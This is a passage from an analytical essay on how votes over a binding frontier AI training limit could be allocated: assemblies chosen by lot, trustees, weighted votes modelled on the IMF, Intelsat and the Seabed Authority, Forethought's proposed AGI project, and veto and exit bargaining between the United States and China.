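Many governments do not answer to their people, but they would cast votes on their people's behalf and would get more votes the more their people have at stake. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that there have been more autocracies. An autocrat who uses AI to watch his opponents may want the technology for that purpose, which is also why his people should fear it.

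Elected governments can also differ sharply from public opinion on limiting AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five American polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. The poll questions differed, and some who said AI was moving too fast might still oppose a binding cap after hearing its drawbacks. Even so, an American bloc vote against a limit would misrepresent many of these adults.

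### Trustees

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people with limited abilities keep power in proportion to their competence and that a trustee hold the rest. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to account correctly for the person's interests, and one person can have different trustees for different matters. Parents look after a child's short-term interests well, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents judge the child's long-term political interests especially well. They therefore suggest spreading children's votes on the main political issues equally over the whole electorate.

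In a worldwide vote, sharing children's votes equally among all adults would take votes away from countries with many children. For example, two countries might each have 100 million people with equal stakes, with children making up half of one population and a fifth of the other. If all 130 million adults share the votes of the 70 million children equally, the younger country ends up with 77 million votes and the older one with 123 million. If the adults of each country share the votes of that country's children, both have 100 million. The second method keeps children's representation in line with their stakes, so a body voting on an AI limit should use it.

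Trustees are much harder to justify for adults. The farmer without a telephone line may know nothing about frontier models, but she is competent, and someone could explain the question to her. Her only difficulty is that nobody has asked her, so appointing a trustee because she is poor would be an insult.

A trustee is easier to defend for people whose government has lost its right to vote for them or won't let them speak. But people would quarrel over who the trustee should be. Exiles know the country and can speak freely, but they may want harsher sanctions than the people who would have to live under them. Civil society groups, such as those in the Global South Alliance, have studied AI and have views on it, but the people they would represent did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. A neighbouring government could also serve as trustee, but it has its own interests.

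### An assembly chosen by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a world citizens' assembly through which ordinary people would set the pace of frontier AI themselves. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they say the assembly should reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of national governments and AI companies. They had already argued for random selection in 2023, with Andrew Sorota, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

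Landemore and Tang's new argument is about trust rather than stakes. American companies say they cannot slow down because China would overtake them, and the American and Chinese governments each fear being the first to stop. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal.

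Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two rival countries, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country then does best to slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. It needs good evidence about its rival rather than a world government to force it, which is why Landemore and Tang want inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own thresholds could reassure a rival government.

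All this depends on whether governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, a country does best by racing, whatever its rival does, and no witness can change that. Donald Trump seems to see it this way. Hendrix notes that he told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might still help by persuading voters that the prize is smaller or the danger greater than he thinks.

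Random selection would divide the say over a limit roughly by population, as in the column for equal stakes. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* explains that everyone has a roughly equal chance of selection in a democratic lottery. Assemblies have between 40 and 800 members, who are often paid and may spend 40 hours or more hearing experts and talking to one another. In an assembly of 500, the developing states could expect about 183 seats, the risk-only populations 122 and the excluded states 18. An assembly of 40 would have a nearly one in four chance of including nobody from the excluded states, and even an assembly of 500 would have less than a one in fifty chance of including a Barbadian.

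Organisers could give people with larger stakes a better chance of selection. If chances were proportional to net stakes, the risk-only populations would have about 240 of the 500 seats and the developing states only 36. This would bring back every problem of measuring stakes, and I think most people would find it stranger than an equal lottery, since members of an assembly are supposed to listen and change their minds. An equal lottery at least puts the farmer and the software developer in the same room, where she can tell him what a disaster would do to her village, though he might not then vote against his own interests.

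The assembly would also need to hear about the right dangers. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI safety probably would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. It gives the example of a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a problem for later. Governments could then have used its verdict for years as a reason to do nothing. Regular meetings would reduce this risk, as would a rule that every verdict expires after a year or two.

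Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the focus on assemblies of this kind and favours studying enduring democratic publics instead. An assembly disbands when its work is done, leaving nobody responsible for defending its decision against a company's lobbyists. A union or a farmers' association would still be there to do so. But the people who bear only risk are often the least organised, and a lottery can reach them even if they have no association.

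*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026) suggests a separate plan with a faster start. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. People would then correct the results in online discussions. National assemblies and referendums would follow, leading to a world assembly convened by the UN. The fast start is realistic, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in a single week.

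But all of those 81,000 people used Anthropic's chatbot. Landemore concedes that a consultation through chatbots might be unrepresentative and that the models summarising it have their own values. In a vote on a limit, the bias would be worse than she suggests because it would run in a known direction. People who use AI are more likely to gain from it, and the two billion who bear only risk would be almost entirely absent. The limit would also bind the companies running the consultation. A lottery that reaches people through visits and paper letters would avoid both problems. It would be slower, but could still take months rather than years.

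Landemore does not expect the result to be enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments find embarrassing to ignore. She hopes that countries refusing to take part would lose access to joint research and chips. Governments would still have to adopt any limit on frontier AI, because it has to bind developers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also set bounds in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and later review whether they acted legitimately.

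Governments could also use panels chosen by lot to decide how to cast their votes. Each country, or group of small countries, could divide its votes as its panel divided. In the example where the people of the developing states had opposing stakes, a panel would split about evenly, so each side would get about 9 billion of their 18 billion votes. That slightly overstates support for the limit, since their stakes would justify 7.5 billion votes for it and 10.5 billion against. But the limit would pass by 35.6 billion to 21 billion, whereas a bloc vote would have defeated it.

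Panels would be hardest to run in the countries whose people most need them. An autocrat could stop citizens from travelling, or punish those who voted against his wishes. Secret ballots and meetings abroad would help a little. If a country refused to allow a panel, its people's vote could go to a government that does not represent them, go to a trustee they did not choose, or not be cast. A panel of recent emigrants, chosen by lot, might be the least bad trustee, provided its votes counted only until the people at home could send their own panel.

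## Weighted votes among states, and states that can walk away

Governments would probably cast most of the votes on a frontier AI limit, whether or not panels chosen by lot told them how to vote. They already accept unequal votes in several international organisations, usually after hard bargaining. The International Monetary Fund gives more votes to larger economies, and the satellite organisation Intelsat gave more to heavier users. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, groups governments by the kind of interest they have. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, counts both the number of governments and the money they contribute.

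### What four organisations treat as a stake

Each member of the IMF gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total. A member's other votes depend on its quota, the amount it pays in, which mainly reflects the size of its economy and how much it trades. Governments negotiate changes to the quotas, so the shares can lag far behind economic changes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and China about 6%, although China's economy is well over half the size of the American one. Changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block a change alone.

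Economic size is a reasonable basis for votes in a fund, since the members with the largest quotas have the most money in it. But the fund's decisions most affect people in countries that borrow. When a government cuts pensions or fuel subsidies to qualify for a loan, its citizens have a great deal at stake, but if the country is poor, it has very few votes. Using IMF votes to decide a limit on frontier AI would be close to weighting stakes by money, which gave the risk-only populations 6% of the votes in the invented world.

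Intelsat measured a country's stake in a way closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite network. Members invested money, paid for the service and shared the returns. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, explains that a country's votes depended on its expected use of the network. This was estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Counting those domestic calls helped the United States because it included Hawaii. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

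Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. On certain matters, including the budget and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the satellites. Simply investing more would not have brought a member more votes, because the treaty text published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, gives each governor votes equal to the part of an investment share that comes from using the satellites for listed purposes, such as international public telecommunications.

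Telephone traffic measures how much people already use a service rather than how much they would gain from it. A country with few telephones would get few votes, even though it might benefit most from its first reliable international line. According to Forethought, the United States also kept developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. If votes on a frontier AI limit depended on AI use, people who bear AI's risks without using it would get no votes.

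The Seabed Authority reserves 18 of the 36 seats on its Council for different kinds of interest, without measuring how much each country has at stake. Four go to large consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed, four to large investors in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same metals from mines on land. Six go to developing countries that represent special interests, such as those of islands, landlocked states and states with large populations. The other 18 seats are allocated to balance the world's regions. Consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting chamber, and the developing countries with special-interest or regional seats form a fourth. If members cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, and it fails if most members of any chamber oppose it.

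The exporters have a chamber because seabed mining could lower the price of what they sell. Any three of the four can therefore block rules for an industry that might bring their countries only losses. An AI body could copy this by giving a chamber to countries that expect mainly risk. Governments would still have to agree on which countries those were, but they could avoid the much harder task of measuring how much harm each person faced. But the Seabed Authority's groups leave out people who would suffer in ways unrelated to metal prices, such as those who fish nearby, unless their government holds a seat.

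The Global Environment Facility also tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the support of governments that make up 60% of the participating countries and provide 60% of the contributions, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone. The rule still ignores population, and a village that depends on a threatened forest has a say only through its government. If an AI body used the same rule with computing power in place of contributions, the United States, which has most of it, could block any limit alone, but China could not.

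### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the satellite model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A coalition of democracies would build AGI together and agree not to do frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty requires the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, so the project would also administer a frontier AI limit. The note is unfinished, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

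The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares. A nonmember would be "in good standing" if it trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack members. It would then receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of the models. The project would exclude nonmembers not in good standing from all AI-related trade.

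| Holder | Share of equity | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 4% |
| The eight other founders | 15% | 5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Up to 91% |
| For sale to other countries and companies | 23% | Depends on the buyers |

Half of the 10% reserve would be divided equally among countries and the other half in proportion to population. If every country outside the nine founders qualified, India would get about 1% and Barbados about 0.03%. If these shares carried votes, an American would still have more than 100 times the voting weight of the average person in the countries sharing the reserve. The shares might carry no votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without joining.

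The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, since these need a simple majority and it would hold more than half the votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to make a major decision without other members. The United States would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders, which is a real check on its power. Forethought wants to give other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

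Because the draft treaty omits the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree, the United States could use the reserve and a few votes from later buyers to reach two thirds against the wishes of all eight partners. It might not need the buyers' votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought all 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes. If the treaty required two thirds of those, the American 52% would be 67.5% of the vote, enough to decide everything alone.

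The limit on training has a similar problem. The draft lets the project change the limit of 10²⁷ calculations as technology improves, but does not list such changes among the major decisions. On a plain reading, the United States could by itself raise or lower the limit for every member. Forethought could easily fix this by adding changes to the limit to the list.

Votes in Intelsat roughly followed each member's use of the system, but the 52% of votes that Forethought would give the United States in its proposed AGI project isn't based on any measure of stakes. Forethought chose that share because the United States leads in AI and would probably dominate even without a project. It admits that the membership is "unjust to most of the world's population", but hopes to avoid the worse outcome of a single government controlling superintelligence.

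Other proposals do not yet include a voting rule. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 but left the arrangements to be worked out with countries willing to join. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal asks governments to explore creating an institution but does not specify how it should make decisions.

### How many votes a large country should have

If governments wanted votes to reflect people's stakes, they would need a way to combine the stakes of a whole population into one delegate's votes. In 1946, while governments were designing the United Nations, the British scientist Lionel Penrose argued that the obvious method, making votes proportional to population, would give large countries too much power.

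Penrose imagined that everyone votes yes or no as if by tossing a coin, and that each country's delegate follows the majority at home. One person decides the national result only if everyone else is evenly split. With 10,000 voters, the chance of this is about 0.8%, and with a million it is about 0.08%. A voter in the larger country is therefore ten times less likely to decide the national result, although the country has a hundred times as many voters. To give voters in both countries equal influence on the final decision, the larger country's delegate needs ten times as much influence as the smaller one's.

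Under the square-root rule, a country with a hundred times the population of another gets ten times the voting power. Voting power is nearly proportional to votes when there are many countries and none is too dominant, so India would have about 71 times as many votes as Barbados. If votes were proportional to population, India would have about 5,000 times as many.

Penrose's reasoning applies to yes-or-no choices, but a training cap can be set at many levels. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) analyse such choices in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*. They assume that each delegate wants what the middle voter at home wants, and that the assembly settles on the level that beats every other in a pairwise vote. If opinions are independent, extreme views tend to cancel out in a large country, so its delegate usually takes a position near the centre, while a small country's delegate is more often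 an outlier. This central position gives the large country an advantage even before it receives any extra votes, and the square-root rule again makes individual influence equal.

The rule fails once compatriots tend to want the same thing. Kurz and colleagues find that votes should then be roughly in proportion to population, because being near the centre no longer gives a large country's delegate much of an advantage. A slight correlation in opinion is enough for this result, since Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) show in *Optimal Apportionment* that it makes the typical size of a country's total gain or loss eventually grow in proportion to its population.

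Suppose each person gains or loses about one unit, and the correlation between any two compatriots' outcomes is only 1%. The typical national total then becomes almost 100 times larger when the population rises from 10,000 to a million. If people's outcomes were independent, it would become only ten times larger. For countries with millions of people, a correlation of 1% is enough to make the square-root rule nearly irrelevant.

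A limit on frontier AI would produce much stronger correlations than that among the views of people in the same country. An export ban on chips would affect a whole country's hospitals, universities and companies, and a pause that left a rival free to continue would worry most people in the country that paused. Weighting votes by population is therefore a better starting point than weighting them by its square root. Governments may still prefer the square root when it suits them. Kurz and colleagues note that Polish leaders invoked Penrose's square-root rule in the negotiations over the European Union's Treaty of Lisbon, when it would have served Poland's interests.

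If one country's people have more at stake than another's, their stakes matter as well as their number. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look for the voting rule that gives the people of a whole union the highest expected welfare. Under this rule, a country's weight depends on the net amount its people stand to gain when its delegate supports a proposal, plus the net amount they stand to lose when the delegate opposes it. This rule is close to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, but it applies to countries and uses what is known before anyone votes on a particular proposal.

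Under this rule, a country gets more votes if its people agree with each other. Consider two countries of 10 million people in which every person would gain or lose one unit from a decision. If 90% of people in the first country usually want the same thing, the net effect on that country is 8 million units. If only 55% agree in the second, the net effect is 1 million, so the first country gets eight times as many votes. This is right if each country must vote as a bloc, but it would be hard to explain to people in the second country, who each have just as much at stake. Letting a country split its votes avoids the problem.

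Barberà and Jackson's rule also sets the share of weighted votes the union needs to change the status quo, based on how the possible gains compare with the possible losses. If every country would gain 9 units from a good limit and lose 1 unit from a bad one, the limit should pass with just over 10% of the weighted votes, because each supporter gains nine times as much as each opponent loses. If countries would lose twice as much from a bad limit as they would gain from a good one, the required share is two thirds.

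On this reasoning, the IMF's 85% requirement would make sense only if the harm from a bad change were almost six times the benefit from a good one. If limits on AI prevent catastrophes, a high threshold is a serious mistake, though governments might not join without one.

Koriyama and colleagues have a separate argument for giving small countries more votes than their share of the population. They assume that winning a vote matters more to people who seldom win than to people who nearly always do. Suppose a union has one country with over half the population and four small ones, all with independent opinions. Under proportional votes, the large country always wins, and each small one gets what it wants only the half of the time that it happens to agree with the large one. If the four could win by voting together, the large country would lose one vote in sixteen, and each small country's success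 rate would rise from a half to nine sixteenths. The total benefit can be greater even though fewer people get their way on the decisions the large country loses.

### Why a reluctant country may need extra votes

Barberà and Jackson assume that the countries belong to the union. Macé and Treibich (2021), in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, study groups that can refuse to join. They find that the best workable rule gives those with the least reason to cooperate more than a proportional share of votes, and sometimes a veto.

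Macé and Treibich's *On the Weights of Sovereign Nations* (2018) gives an example in which five countries repeatedly consider embargoes on tax havens. An embargo works only if all five apply it. The first country is usually against, because it would gain 1 unit in one case out of three and lose 2 in each of the other two. Each of the other countries would gain 2 units in two cases out of three and lose 1 in the third. In Barberà and Jackson's sense, all five have equal stakes, so each should get one vote.

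The table shows what happens on average for each proposal under four arrangements. The benefits are in units.

| Arrangement | Embargoes adopted | Reluctant country | Each other country | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No union | 7% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| One vote each | 69% | −0.49 | 0.94 | 3.26 |
| Three votes for the reluctant country | 46% | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2.47 |
| Three votes and a veto | 30% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.68 |

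Giving each country one vote does the most good, but the reluctant country would be better off alone and so would not join. If it gets three votes instead, it can pass an embargo with any one partner's support, and the partners can overrule it only if all four agree. This leaves it exactly as well off as it would be alone. The others give up about a third of what they would gain from equal votes, but they still do more than four times as well as they would without a union.

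Three votes are enough if somebody can enforce the decisions on every country. Otherwise, the reluctant country might join and then ignore an embargo it dislikes. That depends on how much it values future cooperation. Macé and Treibich assume that each future decision counts five sixths as much as the one before, so all future decisions together count five times as much as today's. To accept a loss of 2 units today, the country would have to gain at least 0.4 units per decision from the union. With three votes it gains nothing over going alone, so it would break the rules. A veto solves this because the country never has to carry out a decision it opposes.

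The Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE, 2019) compares such concessions to carrots. Countries that would comply anyway get their ordinary weight, those that might not comply get more, and those that would refuse to carry out any unwelcome decision get a veto. This fits the origins of the UN Security Council, where five countries can veto a resolution. Macé and Treibich recall that Tom Connally, an American senator, told the other delegations in 1945 that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would have no UN Charter.

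Weaker countries sometimes hold out too. At the 1787 US Constitutional Convention, a delegate from Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones insisted on proportional representation. The small states won equal representation in the Senate. Macé and Treibich's model also favours small countries when countries differ only in population. If decisions are enforceable, each country gets votes in proportion to its population, except that the smallest all get the same minimum.

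In this model, size alone never justifies giving a veto to only some countries. If decisions cannot be enforced, the best rule is either unanimity or a weighted majority without vetoes. The United States and China would therefore have to justify a special veto on other grounds, such as how often the others would outvote them or how well they could do outside the agreement.

### The United States, China and the power to leave

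A frontier AI limit resembles the embargo in that a cap on training would do little if it did not bind American and Chinese developers. But a single vote on a single cap does not allow the bargain that Macé and Treibich describe. In the invented world, the limit would make each person in the frontier states 6 units worse off, so their governments would use any extra votes to defeat it.

Compensation would also be difficult there. The frontier states would lose 10.8 billion units in total, and the other rich states would gain only 6.6 billion, so the other rich states couldn't fully compensate them and still be better off. The risk-only populations would gain 20 billion, which is more than enough, but they are the poorest people in that world and could hardly be expected to pay the richest countries to stop endangering them.

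Extra votes are more useful in a body that makes many decisions. The United States might lose a vote on how often inspectors visit but win one on how strictly they examine Chinese data centres. It and China would each join mainly because the limit also bound the other. A government could then prefer membership to a race even if it expected to lose some votes, provided it had enough votes to win others.

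How many votes it would take to persuade the United States to accept limits on frontier AI depends on what would happen if it refused. In Macé and Treibich's model, one refusal ends cooperation for everybody. If the United States expected other countries to go on limiting themselves after it left, staying out would be more attractive and it would demand more votes. If it expected China to race as well, it would demand fewer. American leaders who believe they would win such a race might refuse however many votes they were offered. The Seabed Authority's rules reserve a Council seat for the United States, as the country that had the largest economy when the Law of the Sea Convention took effect in 1994, but it has still not joined.

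The other countries can also make refusal less attractive. The reluctant country in the embargo example would accept a single vote if staying out left it at least 0.56 units worse off per decision. Forethought describes measures of this kind. The Dutch and their partners could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and a group of countries could close its markets to American AI products. Forethought considers such threats more plausible if governments believe that AGI is near. But the threats might provoke retaliation, and no country could easily make them alone.

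Enforcement can also reduce the need to give powerful countries extra votes, because a veto is useful mainly when a country could ignore decisions. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require two thirds of the founders to agree. If these controls worked, the smaller founders would not have to rely on American goodwill, and the United States would have less to fear from a hostile partner that cheated. But the controls would be hard to test before a crisis, and half of the data centres would be in the United States.

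If both governments insisted on a veto, the body might do very little. If each supported half of all proposed limits and decided independently, only a quarter of the proposals would survive both vetoes. The two might agree more often, especially about dangers that threaten both, such as an AI-designed pathogen. They might also agree to block a rule that protected everyone else from their companies.

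### When leaving is a threat

Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the ability to leave, which they call exit, as a form of power alongside voice, the formal expression of one's views in a decision. They consider some uses of exit legitimate, such as customers putting pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere. They add that in small groups, the ability to leave can make it easier to speak up. They suggest that access to divorce may have helped wives, who often had less than their share of power in a marriage, negotiate with their husbands.

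The United States would be in a stronger position leaving an AI body than a woman is when she leaves a bad marriage. She frees herself from her husband's decisions, but the United States would also continue to expose other countries to the models its companies trained. Barbados could leave too, but its departure would have little effect on anyone else. People who bear only risk have no way out. The power that comes from being able to leave therefore depends mostly on how much damage a country can do from outside, not on how much its people have at stake.

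Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe how power should ideally be distributed. They would take votes away from anyone who influences decisions by threats, so a government that could get its way by threatening to resume a dangerous training programme would deserve fewer. Macé and Treibich look for the best rule that countries would actually accept. Their reasoning could lead to the opposite conclusion, since the same government may refuse to join unless it gets more votes.

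Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument from better outcomes supports making some concession. Their theorem assumes that the group carries out whatever it chooses. If equal votes would cause the reluctant country to leave, the choice in the embargo example is between giving that country three votes, for a total benefit of 2.47 units, and having no union, for a total benefit of 0.59. Refusing the concession would leave all the other countries worse off, so it would be strange to defend the refusal by appealing to their interests.

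The argument from equal respect gives no such support. People in the other four countries have the same stakes as people in the reluctant one and would get a third of the votes, only because their governments are more cooperative. Rewarding reluctance also encourages governments to pretend to be reluctant. A leader who says that AI is dangerous and that his country wants a limit weakens his claim to extra votes, while one who promises never to slow AI development strengthens his. If other governments gave Washington more votes for that reason, Beijing would have a strong reason to become less cooperative too.

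A country's demand for votes is easier to accept when it asks only not to lose by joining. With three votes, the reluctant country in the example gains nothing over going alone, so the whole benefit of cooperation goes to the others. Giving it those votes seems fair, but less so if it would do well alone only because it could impose dangers on its neighbours. Granting the votes to get it to give up that advantage may still be prudent, as paying a ransom can be, but doesn't show that the country deserved them.

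Forethought's 52% vote share for the United States would let it make ordinary decisions over everyone else's objections. The United States would not need a majority just to protect itself from unwelcome decisions. If every decision required two thirds of the votes, just over a third would be enough to block anything. Forethought argues that a majority makes the project faster and more acceptable to American leaders, but it does not show that they would refuse to join with 45%, or with 35% and a right to block. Until someone shows this, giving the United States the power to impose decisions looks more like abandoning the proportionality principle than meeting a condition of American membership.

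A concession should also end when the reason for it ends. The American negotiators of Intelsat accepted less control for their country under the permanent agreement because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought points out that an American lead in AI might grow, which would make the United States less willing to give up votes later. Its draft treaty can postpone the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI exists or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then, other countries might have nothing left to bargain with. Agreeing at the start on a fixed schedule for reducing the extra votes would protect those countries better than a promise to renegotiate.

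The extra votes could also be limited to the decisions that would otherwise keep the country out. A state could have extra votes on how high to set a cap, but not on who pays for inspections or which poor countries get access to medicines. The United States would have much less reason to leave over those questions.

The damage a veto does depends on what happens when members cannot agree. If the body starts without a cap on training, the United States or China could use a veto to block one indefinitely, but if the founding treaty includes a cap, either could use its veto to stop others from weakening it. A fixed cap still becomes weaker as training methods improve, so a government could gradually defeat it by vetoing every reduction. The treaty could prevent this by lowering the cap automatically each year unless members voted to stop. A government with a veto could then block a vote to stop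 the reductions, but it could not stop them alone.
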